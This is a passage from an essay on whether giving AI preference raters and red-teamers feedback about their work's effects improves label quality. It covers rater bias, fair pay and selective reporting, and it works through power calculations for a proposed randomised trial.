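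Delaying the report doesn't prevent this either if the same people are still rating when it arrives. It would be safer to report measures that nearly everyone wants to improve, such as the number of invented sources, and leave out contested ones, such as how often the chatbot refuses. The developer can also check whether raters' labels on hidden verified items shift after each report.

Companies could use purpose as a substitute for decent pay. The experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues offers little support for this, because money improved performance whether or not the work seemed meaningful. *When More can Mean Less* describes a field experiment with low-wage workers at a social enterprise that sold used clothes to fund its mission. The researchers warn that drawing attention to the successes of the people the enterprise helped could backfire, because workers may compare themselves with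 people who are doing better than they are.

A rater on $15 an hour might feel the same way about a report on how much a chatbot has helped highly paid lawyers. Delaying or aggregating the reports does not solve this problem. The vendor has to set fair pay first, and it should pay raters for the time they spend reading reports or attending meetings. The callers in Grant's 2007 experiment earned extra for the donations they raised, but raters on a fixed hourly wage would not share in the gain from their extra effort.

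Finally, a developer might exaggerate. Suppose a batch of labels made no real difference and the developer checks it on 20 independent measures. If each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%

A developer that reports only its best measure would therefore often credit raters with improvements that never happened. It can avoid this by choosing the measure before training and reporting the result whatever it is. Aggregate reports also help, because results for a whole quarter include the failures. Delaying the reports gives staff time to check the figures.

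Learning that a finished job was pointless can reduce people's effort on the next one, so developers will be tempted to keep quiet about failed batches. They could limit the discouragement by telling raters at the start roughly what share of labels usually goes unused, and why. Exaggerated claims about what the ratings change are easy to expose. For example, a vendor that told Google's raters they were directly changing Gemini would be contradicting Google's public statement about what the ratings do.

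### A trial that nobody seems to have run

No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether showing preference raters or red-teamers what their work changed affects the quality of their later work. The Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues comes closest, but all the students in it could watch their program play.

Such a trial would be fairly simple to run with raters. A vendor could randomly divide the raters on a project into two groups with the same tasks, pay and guidelines. One group would receive true results for its batch every two weeks. The other would receive a message of the same length about something neutral, such as software changes, so that both groups got equal attention. The main outcome would be the raters' accuracy on hidden items whose answers experts had verified.

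Suppose raters normally get 70% of these items right, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 73%. That would be worth having. If errors are random, the information in a label grows roughly with the square of its accuracy above 50%, so 100 labels at 73% would be worth about 132 at 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27) / 0.03² ≈ 3,550 items

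This assumes that every judgement is independent, but one rater's judgements tend to resemble one another, because some people are more careful or skilled than others. If each rater judges 50 hidden items and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is 0.05, the number has to rise by a factor of:

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

Each group then needs about 12,250 judgements, or 245 raters. Giving each rater 100 hidden items would lower this only to about 211 raters, and no number of items could lower it below about 178. Testing everyone on another 50 hidden items before the trial could roughly halve the number of raters needed, if each rater's accuracy is stable over time. Even 490 raters in total would be a small share of the contractors on OpenAI's largest projects.

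The reports could improve accuracy by motivating raters or by showing them what to check. For example, raters could take a report that the model now invents fewer sources as a hint to check sources. To separate these effects, a third group could receive the same hint as an ordinary guideline, with no mention of results. If this group improved as much as the group that saw results, the developer could just write better guidelines.

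Raters might also share the reports on Slack, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The vendor could prevent this by assigning whole teams to the same group, though it would then need more raters, because teammates tend to resemble one another. The trial should last at least three months, in case the effect wears off. The vendor should also measure accuracy every week and count everyone who started the trial, so that a group doesn't look better because its careless raters left.

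A trial of this size would be useful even if it found no difference. Its margin of error would be about two percentage points either way, so a result near zero would rule out the three-point gain and suggest that the money would be better spent elsewhere.

A trial with red-teamers would send one group notices of what happened to each report and send the other group only acknowledgements that their reports arrived. The trial should count the different faults each person finds, because counting all successful attacks would reward repetition. If people normally find two faults a month and the developer wants to detect a rise to 2.5, a one-month trial needs at least 141 people in each group. The number needed could be several times higher, because a few red-teamers usually do much of the work. Planting the same faults in everyone's test version would make the comparison fairer, but the trial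 would then show only whether notices help people find the kinds of fault the developer had thought of.
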